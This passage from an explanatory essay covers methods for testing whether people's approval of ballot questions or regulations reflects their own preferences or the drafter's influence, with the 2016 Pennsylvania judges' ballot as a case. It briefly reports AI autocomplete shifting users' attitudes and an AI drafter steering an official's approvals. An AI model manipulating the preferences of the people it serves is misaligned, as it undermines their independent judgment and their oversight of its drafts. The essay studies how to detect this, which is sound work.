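Researchers can learn more by making the decision easier for a random half of the group, for example by giving them more time, and seeing what the people who stop following the wording choose. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures on whether customers let a company use their data.

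| Conditions | Agree either way | Refuse either way | Follow the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder choice | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Easier choice | 45% | 50% | 5% |

When the choice is made easier, another 20 percent of customers give a firm answer. Three-quarters of them refuse, which changes the majority of firm answers from agreement to refusal. This test works only if the easier conditions help people choose what they already prefer without changing their preference.

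People who still follow the wording may have had no earlier preference. Goldin and Reck mention a philosophical view on which such people's choices should carry no weight. Ignoring those choices could change the result of a referendum that needs a two-thirds majority. Suppose that 54 percent of voters approve either way, 26 percent reject either way and 20 percent follow the wording. If officials printed each wording on half the ballots, the proposal would get 64 percent and fail. If they counted only voters with a firm answer, it would get 67.5 percent and pass. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting only those voters may be the best option in such cases, though election officials would probably find it hard to justify discarding a fifth of the votes.

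### A real ballot question in three versions

The wording of a ballot question can change how many people support it. In 2016, Pennsylvania voted on whether to raise the retirement age for judges. Yost's *Ballot Initiatives* describes a poll that September in which registered voters read one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The version for the November ballot got 64 percent support, an earlier official version got 45 percent, and a plain-language version written by the pollsters got 37 percent.

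Applying Goldin and Reck's method to the highest and lowest results gives 37 percent who would say yes to both versions, 36 percent who would say yes to neither, and 27 percent whose answer depends on the wording. The 36 percent may include undecided people.

The versions also differed in content. Yost thinks the November wording did so much better because it left out the judges' current retirement age. Voters who didn't know that age may not have realized that the measure would raise it. Some of the 27 percent were therefore probably responding to missing information, which doesn't fit Goldin and Reck's definition of a framing effect.

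The measure passed by only 51 to 49 percent, although voters saw the wording that had won 64 percent in the poll. Yost thinks a court case and heavy news coverage had probably taught voters what the question meant. The experiment correctly indicated that the wording could decide a close vote, but it predicted the result poorly.

### Other ways to test agreement

Comparing wordings can't detect a drafter who changed what people wanted before they read any version. Other tests look for different kinds of influence.

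| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record preferences before the draft | A change between the record and the vote | Influence before the record, and whether the change was justified | Yes, in experiments |
| Counter-draft from an independent author | Approval that depends on who wrote the text | A slant that both authors share | Yes, in surveys on ballot wording |
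| Option to reject every alternative | Dissatisfaction with the list | Influence that makes people content with the list | Yes, in Puerto Rico's 1998 vote |
| Disclosure, then a second vote | Approval that relied on not knowing the drafter's aim or methods | Influence that survives disclosure | Disclosure in experiments, but apparently no second vote |
| Delayed vote | Approval that fades | Lasting influence, and good reasons that people forget | Only as follow-up surveys |

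#### Keeping a record

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) that a record can reveal influence people would never report.

Opinions can also change because of the news or second thoughts, so the test needs a comparison group that doesn't see the draft. Someone other than the drafter should keep the record, since the choice blindness experiments worked by falsifying such a record.

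The record should include reasons. When Wu made false claims to the language model DeepSeek-R1 about which answer it had chosen, the model accepted 1.5 percent of the claims if it could see its earlier reasoning, but 51.7 percent if it could see only its choice. The difference was much smaller for most of the other models, but the result suggests a risk in having an AI check drafts against a list of preferences without reasons. Wu also suggests that people set out their criteria before they choose. A parent might write that any change to the school day must give children more attention from teachers. Someone could then check a proposal for longer hours against that aim, even if the parent had never considered one.

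Independent agreement is hard to test because asking people what they want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran call such questioning "itself an intervention in preference formation." An official with no view on an obscure safety threshold may invent a view to answer the survey and then defend it.

Researchers could measure this effect by questioning only a random half of the ratifiers beforehand. If 52 percent of the questioned group later approved the draft, compared with 60 percent of the others, the questions lowered approval by 8 points. But this wouldn't show which group had decided better. The early questions may have helped people resist the drafter's influence, or made them cling to a hasty answer.

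#### Asking someone else to write a draft

The Pennsylvania experiments are a simple form of this test, because the pollsters wrote their own versions of the official questions. A fuller test would let the second author change the proposal itself, including its options and exceptions. No one appears to have tried this with a real law or regulation.

A gap in approval between two drafts shows that the drafter matters, but it doesn't show which draft is fairer. In the 2021 experiment, 31 percent overall approved the official wording and 42 percent approved the plainer one. The official wording may have put people off unfairly, or the plainer one may have left out something that would have worried them.

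Giving each person one of the two drafts at random measures how much approval depends on the author. Showing everyone both drafts may protect them better, because they can see what each author left out, but it doesn't measure how people would have responded to the first draft alone. Showing both can also create a menu effect, for example if a weak counter-draft makes the original look better.

An AI counter-draft would be cheap, but it may not be independent. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models they tested had similar slants because they were trained on much of the same internet data. Suppose that 58 percent of officials would approve one AI's draft and 57 percent would approve another's, but only 45 percent would approve a human expert's. A test comparing the two AIs would suggest that the drafter hardly matters, although at least 13 percent of officials would decide differently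 if the expert's draft replaced the first AI's.

Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough. Asking the models for their opinions first wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either, because those opinions only roughly predict how the models edit. A better check would include a human author, or an AI told to argue for a different approach. Human authors can also share a slant, particularly if they work for the same department or learned the subject from the first AI's summary.

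#### Letting people reject the whole list

Most of the tests in the table need an experiment or an extra vote, but "none of the above" needs only another line on the ballot. Voters may choose it for very different reasons, so a follow-up question could ask them which option was missing. But voters whom the drafter had persuaded to want one of the listed options would have no reason to choose "none of the above". Low support for it can therefore mean either that the list was fair or that the drafter was very effective at shaping what voters wanted.

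#### Voting again

If approval falls after the drafter reveals its aim and methods, some of that approval depended on people not knowing about them. If approval stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. In the case of the slanted autocomplete, for example, disclosure came too late to undo the effect. A second vote could therefore match the first because the reasons for approval were good, or because the drafter's influence persisted after disclosure. A large fall is not conclusive either, since people who resent the drafter's methods may reject a good proposal.

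Some people may also repeat their first answer in a second vote to avoid contradicting themselves. To measure this, officials could have a random group vote only once, after the disclosure. If that group approves less often than people voting for the second time, having voted before probably led some people to keep approving.

Delay works best against influence that fades quickly, such as the effect of a single conversation. To tell fading influence from other changes of mind, researchers would need a group that never heard the drafter's case. Few regulations can wait the ten months that Hackenburg and colleagues waited before their follow-up. A drafter that keeps talking to the ratifier during the delay could also renew its influence.

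#### Testing a single official

Random comparisons need many decisions, and their results usually describe a group. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) notes in its discussion of marketing that it is very hard to identify who was most affected without data on individuals. This is a problem when the ratifier is one official with an AI assistant.

A long regulation might provide enough decisions. Suppose it contains 200 numerical limits, and experts consider it reasonable to set each one either strictly or leniently. The AI could choose at random which version of each limit to propose. If the official approved 90 percent of the strict limits and 90 percent of the lenient ones, then they would have approved about 80 percent or more of the limits whichever version the AI proposed. Their approval would be very weak evidence of which version they had wanted.

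The official might be following the AI, or might sincerely think that either version was better than no limit. To help tell which, someone could ask the official to set 20 of the limits before seeing any draft. If the official chose strict limits for nearly all 20 but later approved lenient ones for similar rules, the official should have to explain the difference. No one appears to have run such a test, which would need the official's consent and a final review of every limit before the regulation took effect.
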